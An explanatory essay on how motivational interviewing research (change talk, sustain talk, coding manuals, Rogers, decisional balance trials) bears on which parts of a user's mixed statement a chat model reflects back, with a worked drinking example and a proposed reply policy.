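# Which User Statements a Language Model Should Reflect: What Motivational Interviewing Research Implies

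## Change talk, sustain talk and reflective listening

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are ambivalent about changing a behaviour such as drinking, smoking or skipping their medication. The counsellor asks open questions and repeats back parts of what the client says, so that the client, rather than the counsellor, makes the case for change. The American psychologist William R. Miller first described the method in 1983 in *Motivational Interviewing with Problem Drinkers*, where he treated motivation as a process between two people rather than a trait of the drinker's personality.

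Motivational interviewing grew out of a question about which client statements to reflect. In 1982 Miller was on leave at a clinic near Bergen, Norway, where the therapists role-played clients they found difficult and he showed how he would respond. In *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, Miller (2023) recalls that they interrupted him to ask why, of everything the client had said, he had chosen to reflect that one statement. He realised that he had been following rules he had never put into words, and those discussions led to the 1983 paper.

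The listening in motivational interviewing comes from Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, who held that people change when a counsellor is genuine, accepts them and understands them accurately. Miller added direction, so a motivational interviewer listens much as Rogers did but also guides the talk toward a particular change. The theory is that people who hear themselves argue for a change become more likely to make it, an idea that *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* links to the social psychology of the 1950s and 1960s. The method has since spread beyond alcohol clinics into diabetes education, probation work, sports coaching and schools. Miller reports that by 2022 researchers had described more than 1,900 controlled trials involving it, and its professional network had prepared more than 3,000 trainers. The standard textbook, Miller and Rollnick's *Motivational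 Interviewing* (2023), is in its fourth edition.

Chat models also restate what people tell them, often in the first line of a reply. When a user expresses mixed feelings about a change, the model has to choose which side to address, or which to address first, so the question the Norwegian therapists asked Miller applies to the model too.

### Two kinds of talk

Change talk is anything a person says in favour of changing the behaviour under discussion, and sustain talk is anything they say in favour of keeping it the same. Ambivalent people produce both, often in the same sentence. Miller credits the psycholinguist Paul Amrhein with observing that each category includes several different speech acts. For example, saying that you want to stop drinking is different from saying that you believe you can, and both are different from promising to stop.

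| Kind | Change talk about drinking | Sustain talk about drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "I want to drink less." | "I love the taste of a cold beer." |
| Ability | "I could manage a week without it." | "I'd never be able to stop." |
| Reasons | "I'd have more patience with the kids." | "It helps me unwind." |
| Need | "I have to get this under control." | "I need a drink to fall asleep." |
| Commitment | "I'm going to stop on Monday." | "I'll be drinking this weekend as usual." |
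| Taking steps | "I poured away what was in the house." | "I gave up on quitting this week and bought a case." |

Miller also lists activation, which covers phrases such as "I'm willing to" that lean toward action without promising it. *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, a manual by Houck, Moyers and colleagues for labelling recorded sessions, has no such category. It does have a catch-all for remarks that clearly favour or oppose change but fit nowhere else, such as an admission that one's drinking is a little out of control. Plain reports, such as how many days a week someone drinks, and remarks about the distant past count as neither change talk nor sustain talk.

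The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) tells counsellors in its guide *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019) that they need not sort remarks into these kinds as they go. They do need to recognise whether a remark is change talk or sustain talk, which can be harder than the table suggests. Houck and colleagues code "I must get help" as sustain talk where it means that the person cannot succeed alone. On the next page, they code "I really must get help if I'm going to stop" as change talk. The two entries are difficult to reconcile, and a person or machine labelling such sentences from the words alone would have little basis for choosing between the labels.

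### The target behaviour

Whether a statement is change talk depends on the target behaviour and the direction of change. Houck and colleagues want a clear target that includes both before coding starts, such as stopping smoking, eating more fruit, or taking blood pressure medication as prescribed. "I want to stop taking these pills" is change talk from someone trying to come off sleeping tablets, but sustain talk from a patient who keeps missing doses of a blood pressure drug. The statement must also be linked to the target during the conversation. In a session about heart disease, a wish for less stress counts as neither kind of talk until the client or the counsellor connects stress with the heart.

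Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2014), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, show that whether a statement counts as change talk depends on the goal. If the goal is to give up smoking, "I need to quit smoking" is change talk. If the goal is only to reach a decision about smoking, "I need to make a decision" is change talk and "I need to quit smoking" is not. They also note that exercising more and eating less might suit a patient who has just learned that their body mass index is over 25, but not a client with anorexia. SAMHSA concludes that a counsellor cannot evoke change talk until counsellor and client have identified a target.

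### Kinds of reflection

A reflection is a statement that gives back something the client has said or seems to mean. If the counsellor's voice rises at the end, Houck and colleagues code the utterance as a closed question and call it a "spoiled reflection".

Simple reflections restate or lightly rephrase what the client said, while complex reflections add meaning or emphasis that the client did not supply. If a client says that the court sent him, "That's why you're here" is simple, while "That's the only reason you're here" is complex because the counsellor added "only". Every complex reflection is therefore partly a guess. In an example from SAMHSA, a client drinks because he is lonely. The counsellor considers what "lonely" might mean for him, offers "You drink because it is hard for you to make friends", and waits to find out whether that was right.

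An amplified reflection overstates what the client said. In SAMHSA's example, a client says he can't quit smoking pot because all his friends smoke it, and the counsellor replies that he really can't quit because he would be too different from his friends. If the counsellor says this without sarcasm, it may lead the client to back away from the exaggeration and argue for quitting himself.

A double-sided reflection states both the client's reasons for change and their reasons against it. It can be simple or complex, depending on how much the counsellor adds to what the client said. SAMHSA advises counsellors to join the halves with "and" and to put the change talk second, so that they acknowledge the client's ambivalence while still favouring change.

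Reflecting a mixed statement always involves a choice. Houck and colleagues imagine a client who badly wants to quit but doubts that she can. The counsellor may reflect the doubt, the desire, or both. A coder marks a reflection of the doubt with a minus, the desire with a plus, both with both signs, and neither with a zero. Reflecting the doubt, the desire, or both would be accurate, so the counsellor cannot choose among them on accuracy alone. Even a counsellor who reflects both must choose which side to put last and what word to put between them.

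The choice of what to reflect also affects how raters judge the counsellor. Moyers and colleagues describe a patient who says he is not ready to test his blood sugar every day but could do it once a week or so. Reflecting that he is considering a weekly check raises the counsellor's mark for encouraging change talk, while reflecting how hard it is to fit the test in every day lowers a separate mark for playing down sustain talk.

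### One message and four replies

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that drinking ruins their sleep but is the only thing that gets them through Sunday night. If the goal is to drink less, the first half is a reason to change and the second half is a reason not to. The four replies below are all reflections that add almost nothing to the user's words.

| Name | Reply |
|---|---|
| Sleep only | "Drinking is ruining your sleep." |
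| Sunday only | "Drinking is the only thing that gets you through Sunday night." |
| Sunday, then sleep | "Drinking is the only thing that gets you through Sunday night, and it's ruining your sleep." |
| Sleep, then Sunday | "Drinking is ruining your sleep, and it's the only thing that gets you through Sunday night." |

The sleep-only reply encourages the user to say more about sleep, such as waking at three, how Monday morning feels, or perhaps what a sober week would be like. But it leaves out the user's statement that Sunday nights are hard, so the user may repeat it more forcefully.

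The Sunday-only reply prompts the user to talk about Sunday nights. The user may describe dread of the working week or an empty flat, and each detail is likely to strengthen their reasons to drink. But this reply may also be the quickest way to learn why the user drinks. Moyers and colleagues accept that counsellors sometimes attend to sustain talk to build rapport, but advise them to spend no longer on it than necessary.

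The reply that mentions Sunday first and sleep second shows the user that both halves of their statement were understood, and it ends with the downside. SAMHSA recommends this order, presumably because people tend to respond to the last thing the other speaker said. If so, the user's next message would naturally be about sleep.

The sleep-then-Sunday reply contains the same information but ends with Sunday night, which leaves the reason to drink fresh in the user's mind. It is also the most literal of the four replies, since it keeps the user's order. A model that paraphrases messages from beginning to end will produce it even if nobody chose that order deliberately.

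All of this assumes the goal is to drink less, but the user complained about their sleep and never named that goal. A counsellor in SAMHSA's guide meets a similar client, Marla, who comes home exhausted, drinks in front of the television until she falls asleep, and then struggles to get to work on time. The counsellor's first reflection is already selective, since it picks up her worry about sleep and work and leaves out the exhaustion. But the counsellor lets Marla choose the goal by asking what she would like to change. Marla says she thinks she needs to stop drinking completely for a while. The counsellor proposes stopping as the focus of their conversations only after she says this, and asks whether that is all right with her.

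### How researchers code a session

Researchers study such choices across hundreds of sessions by sorting what people say into categories and counting them. The Motivational Interviewing Skill Code involves three passes through each recording. On the first, a coder listens without stopping and rates the whole session on several five-point scales. On the second, a trained listener divides the speech into utterances, each a complete thought, so a client who gives four reasons for quitting without pausing produces four utterances. On the third, a coder, preferably a different person, gives every utterance exactly one code.

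The usual summary of the client's side is the percentage of change talk:

change talk ÷ (change talk + sustain talk) × 100

The Sunday-night message contains one utterance of change talk and one of sustain talk, so it scores 50 per cent. If the next message adds three reasons to drink, the score falls to 20 per cent. If it adds three complaints about sleep instead, the score rises to 80 per cent. Houck and colleagues dropped the strength ratings that earlier versions of the measure had for client speech, so "I'm killing myself" counts the same as a remark about the price of drinks in bars.

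How the listener divides the speech affects how it is coded. When several utterances have been mistakenly combined into one unit, Houck and colleagues tell the coder to code the last complete one. A coder who received the Sunday-night message as a single unit would therefore record only the sustain talk and omit the complaint about sleep.

The Treatment Integrity scales of Moyers and colleagues measure the counsellor's behaviour. A rater listens to a random 20-minute segment and gives four scores from 1 to 5, starting from 3 by default. Partnership and empathy concern the relationship, while cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk concern technique. The rater also counts specific kinds of utterance, such as questions, affirmations, and simple and complex reflections. For good practice, Moyers and colleagues suggest an average of 4 on each pair of scores and two reflections for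 every question, but these thresholds rest mostly on expert opinion.

These scales favour reflecting change talk over sustain talk. Giving the two equal time is one example of a middling 3 on cultivating change talk, and a counsellor who fully draws out both sides, as in a formal weighing of pros and cons, gets a low score for softening sustain talk. Moyers and colleagues acknowledge that an interview with a low score on cultivating change talk may still be highly empathic and clinically appropriate, and that the scales are of limited value when the clinician does not want to influence the client toward any particular goal. A chatbot that scored high on the two technical scales would be steering its users, whether or not that was appropriate.

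To show whether a given reflection drew out a given answer, researchers need the order of events, which is missing from a percentage for the whole session or a rating of the counsellor. In the *Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE) Coder's Manual*, Martin, Moyers and colleagues have coders number all client and therapist utterances in a single series, so that an analyst can see which kinds of utterance tend to directly follow which. Suppose that 40 per cent of a client's utterances are change talk overall, but 60 per cent of those that directly follow a reflection of change talk are. The analyst then tests whether chance could explain a gap that large. Houck and colleagues also record the order of utterances in their own code, and they ask coders to split a double-sided reflection into its two halves wherever possible. The Sunday-then-sleep reply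 is coded as a minus followed by a plus, and the sleep-then-Sunday reply as a plus followed by a minus, so a researcher can compare what clients say after each.

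## The case for reflecting the reasons to change

Marla's counsellor reflected her worry about sleep and work but not her exhaustion. The developers of motivational interviewing would approve. Miller, his co-author Stephen Rollnick, the psychologist Gary Rose and Theresa Moyers, who worked on the rating scales, think a listener should draw out a person's arguments for change and reflect them more fully than the arguments against.

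Proponents of motivational interviewing start from the observation that someone who drinks too much can usually list reasons to cut down as well as reasons to carry on. According to SAMHSA's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), ambivalence itself is often the obstacle to change, rather than a lack of knowledge or skill. If the counsellor supplies the reasons to cut down, the client is left to spend the session arguing for drinking and may come away more convinced by that argument.

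Miller, in *Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, predicts that a client who argues as much for change as against it will stay the same. He adds that the balance depends heavily on what the interviewer does. If he is right, a listener who gives both sides equal attention influences the client too, by helping to keep the client's arguments balanced.

### Why hearing oneself might matter

Miller developed the method from his clinical work and then linked the idea that people talk themselves into change to two theories in social psychology. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and that they reduce it by changing whichever is easier to change. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had students work on dull tasks and then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the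 next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The $20 was enough to justify the lie, but the $1 was not, so students who received $1 could reduce their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the same result without assuming that the students felt any discomfort. Bem proposed that people work out their own attitudes partly as an onlooker would, from what they say and do and the circumstances, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear. On this account, a student paid $1 to praise the tasks concludes that he must have liked them, while one paid $20 concludes that he did it for the money.

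The two theories make different predictions about the user who drinks on Sunday nights. Dissonance theory predicts tension between "drinking is ruining my sleep" and the next drink. The user may relieve it by drinking less, or by deciding that sleep doesn't matter much. SAMHSA warns that too much tension can make change seem impossible, and advises counsellors to show acceptance so that clients can tolerate it. Self-perception theory predicts that users who hear themselves complain about drinking will infer that they want to cut down, and that users who hear themselves defend it will infer that they don't. Self-perception theory seems to fit motivational interviewing better, because ambivalent people's feelings don't give them a clear answer.

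Both theories imply that the person must not feel coerced. Pressure gives the speaker an excuse for what they said, which leaves little dissonance to resolve, and an onlooker would discount a forced confession. A counsellor who pressures a client into admitting a drinking problem should therefore gain very little.

The laboratory evidence for this condition is weaker than it once looked. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Some participants wrote an essay against their own views after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse, others were given little choice about writing one, and a third group wrote a neutral essay. Compared with those who wrote the neutral essay, participants who argued against their own views shifted toward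 what they had written. Being free to refuse made no significant difference to the size of that shift.

The first result supports the claim that people are persuaded by arguments they make themselves. The second weakens the usual explanation of why coercion spoils this effect, although being told to write an essay is much milder than being told to admit to a drinking problem. In the clinic, clients under pressure tend to argue back, which is a better reason for counsellors to avoid pressure.

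### From training to behaviour

Miller and Rose combined these ideas into a causal chain in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*. In outline it runs:

training → counsellor behaviour → client talk → commitment → behaviour change

Training clinicians in motivational interviewing does not always change what their clients say. Clinicians who attended a workshop believed they had learned the method, but recordings showed only modest changes in how they worked and no change in what their clients said. In a later trial with 140 clinicians, those who only studied a manual and videotapes had not improved after four months. Those who attended a two-day workshop and then received personal feedback or coaching did improve, and their clients produced more change talk, meaning statements in favor of changing.

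The second link is that a counsellor's skilled use of the method should lead the client to produce more change talk and less sustain talk. Miller and Rose cite an experiment in which clients argued for change more when counsellors gave feedback in a listening style than in a confrontational one.

Client talk then leads to commitment. Statements of desire, ability, reasons and need are preparatory, because a person may want to stop drinking, and know why, without having decided to stop. Miller and Rose treated commitment separately after early counts of change talk failed to predict outcomes and Amrhein found that the strength of clients' commitment predicted them better. They also included a direct path from preparatory talk to behaviour, because some people change without announcing a decision.

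Miller and Rose doubt that commitment language itself causes people to change. They remark that chanting "I will change" a hundred times seems unlikely to make it happen. Such language may instead be a sign that something has already changed privately. If so, a listener who elicits it has not necessarily caused that change.

The chain contains two hypotheses with different consequences for a chatbot. The technical hypothesis is that the method works by raising change talk and lowering sustain talk. The relational hypothesis is that empathy, collaboration and respect for the client's autonomy themselves promote change, whatever the client says. If the relational hypothesis alone were true, a warm and accurate model could reflect either side of the Sunday-night message and do equally well.

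An early study supports the relational hypothesis. Miller trained nine counsellors to deliver behaviour therapy to problem drinkers, and three supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The ranking accounted for about two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later and a quarter of it after two years. Nine counsellors are too few to establish the size of the effect, but outcomes differed far more between counsellors than between the treatments compared.

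Miller and Rose cite a randomised trial as evidence for the technical hypothesis. Drinkers who received a treatment based on motivational interviewing cut their heavy drinking more than those who received nondirective counselling. The trial favours the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the effect of choosing what to reflect, because the two treatments also differed in other ways.

### What to do with each kind of talk

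When counsellors hear change talk, they should reflect it and invite more. SAMHSA suggests asking for an example, asking "what else", or asking how life might look in a year if the client made the change. Counsellors should follow each open question with at least two reflections before asking another. This is partly so that clients hear their own argument three times, first when they make it, then when the counsellor reflects it, and again in the summary. In *Responding to Change Talk (Part 3)* (2025), the University of North Carolina's Center for AIDS Research advises clinicians to concentrate on the change talk when a client speaks both for and against change at once.

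Counsellors also have to respond to sustain talk. In SAMHSA's example, a client says he has no plans to quit drinking, and the counsellor replies that abstinence wouldn't work for him right now, then lets him respond. The counsellor hasn't agreed that he shouldn't quit, and the client has no one to argue against. UNC CFAR's *Responding to Sustain Talk (Part 2)* (2025) borrows an example from Miller and Rollnick in which a client denies that anger is his problem. The clinician reflects that his anger hasn't caused any real difficulties, and the client answers that of course it has, given how many fights he gets into. Real clients won't always respond this way, but the example shows why these writers expect a plain reflection of sustain talk to bring out the client's own reasons to change.

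A counsellor can also reframe what the client said. In SAMHSA's example, a woman complains that her husband nags her about drinking, and the counsellor acknowledges her frustration and suggests that he is worried about her. The counsellor can instead say that the decision is the client's, so the client doesn't need to defend it. The counsellor should not argue or ask for more reasons to stay the same.

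Miller once wrote a treatment manual that broke this rule. It required therapists to present assessment results partway through a single session and to ask for a plan at the end, whether or not the client was ready. Among clients who later did badly, commitment to abstinence dropped at both points. Miller and Rose suspect that therapists following the manual kept pushing when clients resisted.

### How raters score it

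The two technical scales in the Treatment Integrity manual measure how well a counsellor follows this advice. Moyers and colleagues describe the counsellor at each score roughly as follows.

| Score | Cultivating change talk | Softening sustain talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows no particular interest in the client's reasons to change | Keeps drawing out more or deeper reasons not to change |
| 2 | Notices reasons to change now and then, and often lets them pass | Usually explores the reasons not to change |
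| 3 | Often responds to reasons to change, but misses some | Favours the reasons not to change, with some moves away from them |
| 4 | Responds consistently and encourages more | Usually avoids dwelling on the reasons not to change |
| 5 | Works throughout to deepen and strengthen the reasons to change | Works throughout to weaken the reasons not to change |

A listener who gives both sides equal time can score a 3, the midpoint, on the first scale. On the second scale, a 3 describes someone who leans toward the status quo, and no score describes an even-handed listener.

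The behaviours that Moyers and colleagues list under a score of 1 for cultivating change talk include a counsellor supplying the reasons for change instead of drawing them from the client, and only providing education. A chatbot that answered the Sunday-night message with a paragraph on how alcohol disrupts sleep would be doing both, even if the paragraph was accurate and well meant.

The softening scale's examples of a 4 include paying sustain talk minimal attention and showing little curiosity about it, but Moyers and colleagues observe that therapists who try to soften sustain talk without first building collaboration often fail. They describe a frequent trade-off between building a relationship and steering the talk. In a training tape they discuss, known as the Rounder tape, the clinician's first twelve responses appear to acknowledge sustain talk, which then increases. They do not call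 this a mistake, and the clinician softens sustain talk well later in the session, once the partnership exists. Doing worse on one scale early in a session may make a later gain possible, which is one reason to rate the session as a whole.

### A policy for a model

A developer who accepted this view could give a chat model the following instructions:

1. If the user has not named a change they want, ask what they would like to be different.
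2. When the user gives a reason to change, reflect it and ask one question that invites them to say more.
3. When the user gives a reason not to change, reflect it accurately once. Don't argue with it or ask for more reasons like it.
4. When a message contains both, reflect the reason not to change first, join the halves with "and", and finish on the reason to change.
5. If the user repeats a reason not to change, assume the earlier reflection was inadequate and attend to that reason fully before returning to the change.
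6. Leave the decision with the user, and offer facts or advice only if they ask or agree to hear it.

The list leaves out amplified reflections, which need the right tone of voice to avoid sounding sarcastic. In writing, a user might take "Nothing else could ever get you through a Sunday" as mockery, or as agreement from a source they trust.

In *CAMI*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) built a similar counselling agent. It estimates whether the client is not yet considering change, weighing it up, or committed to it, and searches a tree of topics, such as health and money, for one that elicits change talk. It then selects up to two counselling techniques. If it selects two, it drafts a reply for each and a third that combines them, and picks the draft that is most coherent with the conversation. A developer enforcing the fourth instruction would need to check it at this last step,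 because a reply that ends on Sunday night can be just as coherent as one that ends on sleep. Yang and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the client's problem before the conversation begins, whereas the Sunday-night user has only complained about it.

Under the policy, the model's first reply to that user would be "Drinking is the only thing that gets you through Sunday night, and it's ruining your sleep. What would you like to be different?" Putting the sleep problem second already leans toward drinking less, but the question lets the user name another goal, or none.

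Suppose the user answers that they want to stop waking at three in the morning and think they should drink less. The model reflects that they want to sleep through the night and think drinking less would help, without adding reasons of its own. It then asks what Monday would be like after a full night's sleep. If the user says instead that they are not giving up their Sunday drink, the model replies that the drink matters to them and the choice is theirs, and asks what, if anything, they would like to do about their sleep.

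The user might also reply that the model has no idea how bad Sundays get. The fifth instruction then applies, and the model should ask what Sunday nights are like and keep discussing the answer. The user will give more reasons to drink, but may also reveal that they are lonely, frightened of work or in serious distress. The model would have missed this if it had immediately returned to the subject of sleep.

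## The case for reflecting both sides evenly

A model that keeps returning to the subject of sleep gives one half of the Sunday-night message more weight than the other. Carl Rogers, whose way of listening Miller adopted, thought the client should decide which half matters more. In his view, a listener should take the reasons for drinking as seriously as the reasons for cutting down.

The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who studied how people make hard choices, gave another argument for treating the two sides evenly. They thought people regret a decision less if they first weigh everything for and against it. This argument is about the quality of the decision, while Rogers's is about what acceptance does for a person, so one could be wrong even if the other is right.

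### Rogers's trust in the client

Rogers believed that most people have a drive to become mature, independent and productive, and that a counsellor should rely on this drive rather than on his own powers. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) wrote that to release this drive, the counsellor must leave clients responsible for themselves and let them voice any attitude, however absurd or contradictory. The counsellor must reflect those attitudes with an acceptance that "involves neither approval nor disapproval", and give up questioning, advice, persuasion and even reassurance.

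Rogers expected a predictable sequence to follow. Clients express what moves them, discover attitudes they had denied, see themselves more clearly, choose new goals and act on them. He thought the process was the same for a student unhappy in her dormitory, who needed three interviews, and for a young man close to a schizophrenic break, who needed thirty. Rogers cared how his clients turned out, but he thought they would move toward health without being pushed and knew the way better than the counsellor did.

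He was more confident than his evidence justified. He relied on clinical experience and on an analysis of recorded cases by the researcher Snyder, who found that clients under this kind of counselling moved from emotional release to insight and then to positive choices. That analysis can't show how the clients would have done with more direction.

Arnold (2014), in *Behind the Mirror*, traces how Rogers's idea of reflection developed. In the early version, the counsellor accepts each remark as it comes. Clients then feel safe enough to say more, and once they have expressed enough of their negative feelings, positive feelings and insight emerge. A counsellor who welcomed some remarks more than others would interrupt this process.

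When a user talks at length about Sunday nights, Miller therefore expects the reasons to drink to grow stronger as the user repeats them. Rogers would instead expect the user to stop defending the drinking once nobody challenges it, and then to look at it more honestly.

Rogers also disliked steering in itself. In *Empathic*, he criticised a society that was delighted to have a technology for shaping people toward a therapist's goals, even without their knowledge. He wanted listeners to set aside their own views for a time and keep checking whether they had understood. In his example, a man in a group makes vaguely negative remarks about his father, and the facilitator suggests that he might be angry. The man says no. He half accepts "dissatisfied", then readily accepts "disappointed" and begins to talk about his childhood. The man chose among the facilitator's guesses by comparing each with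 what he felt.

### How a decisional balance works

A counsellor who follows the client, as Rogers recommended, will not necessarily give both sides equal time. If the client spends the whole hour on reasons to drink, the counsellor will spend it reflecting those reasons. A decisional balance gives both sides equal time by asking the client about each, but Rogers told counsellors to avoid that kind of question.

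The idea goes back at least to Benjamin Franklin's 1772 letter to his friend Joseph Priestley. Franklin thought decisions were hard because the reasons for and against never come to mind together, so people waver depending on which set is in mind. He divided a sheet of paper into two columns and listed reasons for each side over three or four days. He then struck out reasons that cancelled each other, such as one argument in favour that seemed worth two against, until he could see which side outweighed the other.

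Janis and Mann turned this into a counselling procedure in *Decision Making* (1977). Their grid had sixteen cells. For each of two options, the client listed gains and losses, both for themselves and for other people, and did so once for practical consequences and once for feelings and values. Later researchers reduced the grid to four cells. A counsellor using the short version might proceed like this:

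1. Agree on the two options with the client, such as carrying on as now or drinking less.
2. Ask about the advantages of carrying on, and keep asking until the client has no more to add.
3. Ask about the disadvantages of carrying on with the same patience.
4. Ask both questions again about drinking less.
5. Go through the completed grid with the client and ask how much each entry matters.
6. Leave the decision to the client, who may also decide to wait.

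The Sunday-night user might fill in the grid as follows.

| Option | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Drink on Sundays as now | "It gets me through the night." | "It's ruining my sleep." |
| Drink less on Sundays | "I'd be rested on Monday." | "I'd have to sit there feeling awful." |

The advantages of drinking and the disadvantages of drinking less are both sustain talk, so half of the procedure is asking for sustain talk. If the user gives equal numbers of reasons for each side, Miller would expect no change. Janis and Mann would not have minded that result, because they wanted the client to decide well and did not try to influence the choice.

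Laboratory research supports part of their claim. *Pre- versus postdecisional deliberation and goal commitment* (Nenkov and Gollwitzer, 2012) reviews experiments that compared people weighing an open question with people planning something they had already decided to do. Those weighing a question judged their control over events more realistically and predicted more accurately whether their romantic relationships would last. People who judge their situation more accurately should make better choices, but these experiments did not follow participants to see whether they did.

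There is much less evidence about regret. Miller (2013), in *Confessions of a Recovering Trainer / What about Decisional Balance?*, remarks that there is "curiously little experimental evidence" that a decisional balance helps people choose or reduces their regret afterwards. He still recommends it for clients deciding whether to adopt a child or donate a kidney, where he thinks the counsellor should stay neutral. His reasons are ethical, since nobody had shown that the procedure has the benefits Janis and Mann promised.

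### Even listening takes work

Rogers himself did not respond evenly. In 1966 Charles Truax, who worked with him on psychotherapy research, analysed recordings of one of Rogers's long, successful cases. Truax examined whether Rogers's empathy, warmth or directiveness varied with nine classes of client behaviour. He found that Rogers responded differently to five of them, and that four of those five increased over the course of therapy.

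Truax took this as a sign that Rogers was reinforcing some kinds of talk, much as a reward strengthens a habit. One case can't establish that, because a client who was getting better might have said more of what Rogers liked to hear even if Rogers hadn't shown that he liked it. Truax's nine classes also didn't correspond to change talk and sustain talk. But whatever caused the client to improve, Rogers did respond unevenly, even though he had better reason than almost anyone to avoid it.

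Rogers noticed something similar when he and his students played back his recorded interviews. They could pinpoint a single response after which a client's talk turned superficial, or a single remark that turned dull talk into self-exploration. If one response can do that, a listener influences the conversation whether he means to or not. Rogers also reports that therapists judge their own empathy poorly, and that clients' ratings agree with independent judges' ratings better than therapists' own ratings do, so therapists are probably no better at judging whether they have been even-handed.

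In his early work, Rogers relied on the counsellor's self-discipline to solve this problem. Arnold describes the counsellor of the 1940s as full of insights about the client that he must keep to himself. Rogers and his student Jonathan Wallen thought the counsellor needed only two responses, a simple acceptance such as "I see" and the reflection of feeling. This still left the counsellor some choice about what to reflect. When a client complains that his wife is inconsiderate, Rogers and Wallen suggest "You feel that she is pretty selfish". Arnold points out that this reflects the client's opinion of his wife but not his feeling, which is resentment.

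Rogers later came to think that so much restraint made counsellors insincere, and he began treating a reflection as a tentative understanding that the client could correct. Such corrections help more with accuracy than with evenness. The Sunday-night user has no reason to correct "Drinking is ruining your sleep", since it is true, and may not notice that the reply left something out.

Someone who wanted a model to reflect evenly would therefore have to check its replies much as Truax checked Rogers's, by comparing what it does after the user gives reasons to change with what it does after the user gives reasons not to. The comparison would have to include questions as well as reflections, because a model could reflect both sides equally often and still ask "Can you tell me more?" only about sleep. The model would also have to vary which side it put last, or let the user choose which to discuss,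 for example by saying, "Drinking gets you through Sunday night, and it's ruining your sleep. Which of those would you rather talk about?"

### Decisional balance when the aim is change

Miller and Rollnick themselves used to recommend exploring the pros and cons. The first edition of their textbook, in 1991, included this exercise, called the decisional balance, as a clinical procedure. They did not advise against using it with ambivalent clients whom the counsellor hopes to help change until the third edition, in 2013. By then Miller and Gary Rose had searched for every outcome study of it. Miller reports that, with one exception, a decisional balance either had no effect on people who had not yet decided to change or reduced their commitment. The studies he summarises vary a good deal in quality.

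Collins and Carey (2005) tested the procedure by itself in *Lack of effect for decisional balance as a brief motivational intervention*. They randomly assigned 131 college students at risk of alcohol problems to three groups. One group discussed the pros and cons of their drinking with an interviewer for 30 minutes, another wrote them down, and a third only answered questions about their drinking. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they drank or in their alcohol-related problems over the next six months.

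Students who talked to an interviewer listed more disadvantages of drinking and more advantages of cutting down than those who wrote alone. The interviewers may have encouraged these answers unintentionally, or the students may have said what they thought an interviewer wanted to hear. Either way, the interviewer's presence seems to have made a procedure meant to be balanced favor cutting down. Within the interview group, students who listed more pros relative to cons of cutting down also changed their drinking more, although they may have been readier to change before the interview.

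In 2006 Kate Carey and colleagues published a larger trial with 509 heavy-drinking students. Some received a brief motivational interview, some received the same interview with a decisional balance added, and others received neither. After a month, students who had the basic interview had improved more than the comparison students on every measure of drinking, but those who had the expanded interview had not. The researchers suspected that the decisional balance had reminded students of what they enjoyed about drinking.

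This is the best evidence that exploring both sides can reduce some of the benefit of a motivational interview, but it is one result. One version did better than the comparison group and the other did not, which is weaker evidence than a clear difference between the two versions would be. Brief motivational interviews also fail fairly often without any decisional balance. In *Effectiveness of brief motivational interviewing for alcohol misuse*, a review of 32 trials, about a quarter of the trials showed no significant improvement in the main drinking outcomes.

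The exception was *Reducing heavy drinking in college males with the decisional balance* (LaBrie, Pedersen and colleagues, 2006), in which 47 college men discussed the pros and cons of drinking less. A month later the men were drinking less often and having fewer drinks each time. The study had no control group, but the researchers also asked about unsafe sex, which the men had not discussed, and found no change. The same researchers later had 41 men discuss the pros and cons of using condoms. Those men reported using condoms more but drinking as much as before.

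These results suggest that the conversation affected the behaviour it was about, or at least what the men reported about it. But they provide little evidence about reflecting both sides evenly, because in the drinking study, after completing the grid, the interviewer went back to each man's most important reasons for drinking less and explored only those. Miller considers this motivational interviewing preceded by a decisional balance.

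In *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues (2014) discuss these trials alongside two meta-analyses of programmes for student drinkers. In the earlier one, which covered 62 studies, programmes that included a decisional balance reduced alcohol-related problems slightly more in the short term than those that didn't. In the later one, the seven face-to-face programmes with a decisional balance reduced the amount students drank less than the 26 programmes without it did. In both meta-analyses, the programmes being compared also differed in other ways. Gaume and colleagues call the findings mixed, with some sign of harm, which seems fair.

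### People who have decided and people who have not

Nenkov and Gollwitzer thought that weighing pros and cons might help some people and hinder others, depending on whether they had already made up their minds. In their first two studies, they asked some students to name a goal they had decided to pursue and others to name one they were still undecided about, such as changing their major. Each student rated their commitment to the goal before and after listing the immediate and delayed consequences, good and bad, of pursuing it and of not pursuing it.

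| Study | Students | Commitment before | Commitment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (58 students, 7-point scale) | Decided | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| First | Undecided | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Second (118 students, 9-point scale) | Decided | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Second | Undecided | 7.1 | 6.8 |

The shifts are modest, but they go in opposite directions in both studies. In the second study, Nenkov and Gollwitzer also asked students how likely each consequence was. Undecided students rated the consequences in favour of their goal 64 per cent likely on average, and those against it 65 per cent. Students who had decided rated the consequences against their goal 66 per cent likely, but those in favour 80 per cent. They seem to have protected their decision by becoming more optimistic about it.

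In the third study, 87 adults worked on very hard anagrams. After listing pros and cons, those who had chosen their task kept at it for about 15 minutes on average, compared with five minutes for those who had not chosen. When the undecided people could list whatever came to mind, they averaged 0.4 advantages and 1.1 disadvantages. A listener who followed such a person's lead would hear mostly objections, and would have to ask about the advantages to keep the conversation even.

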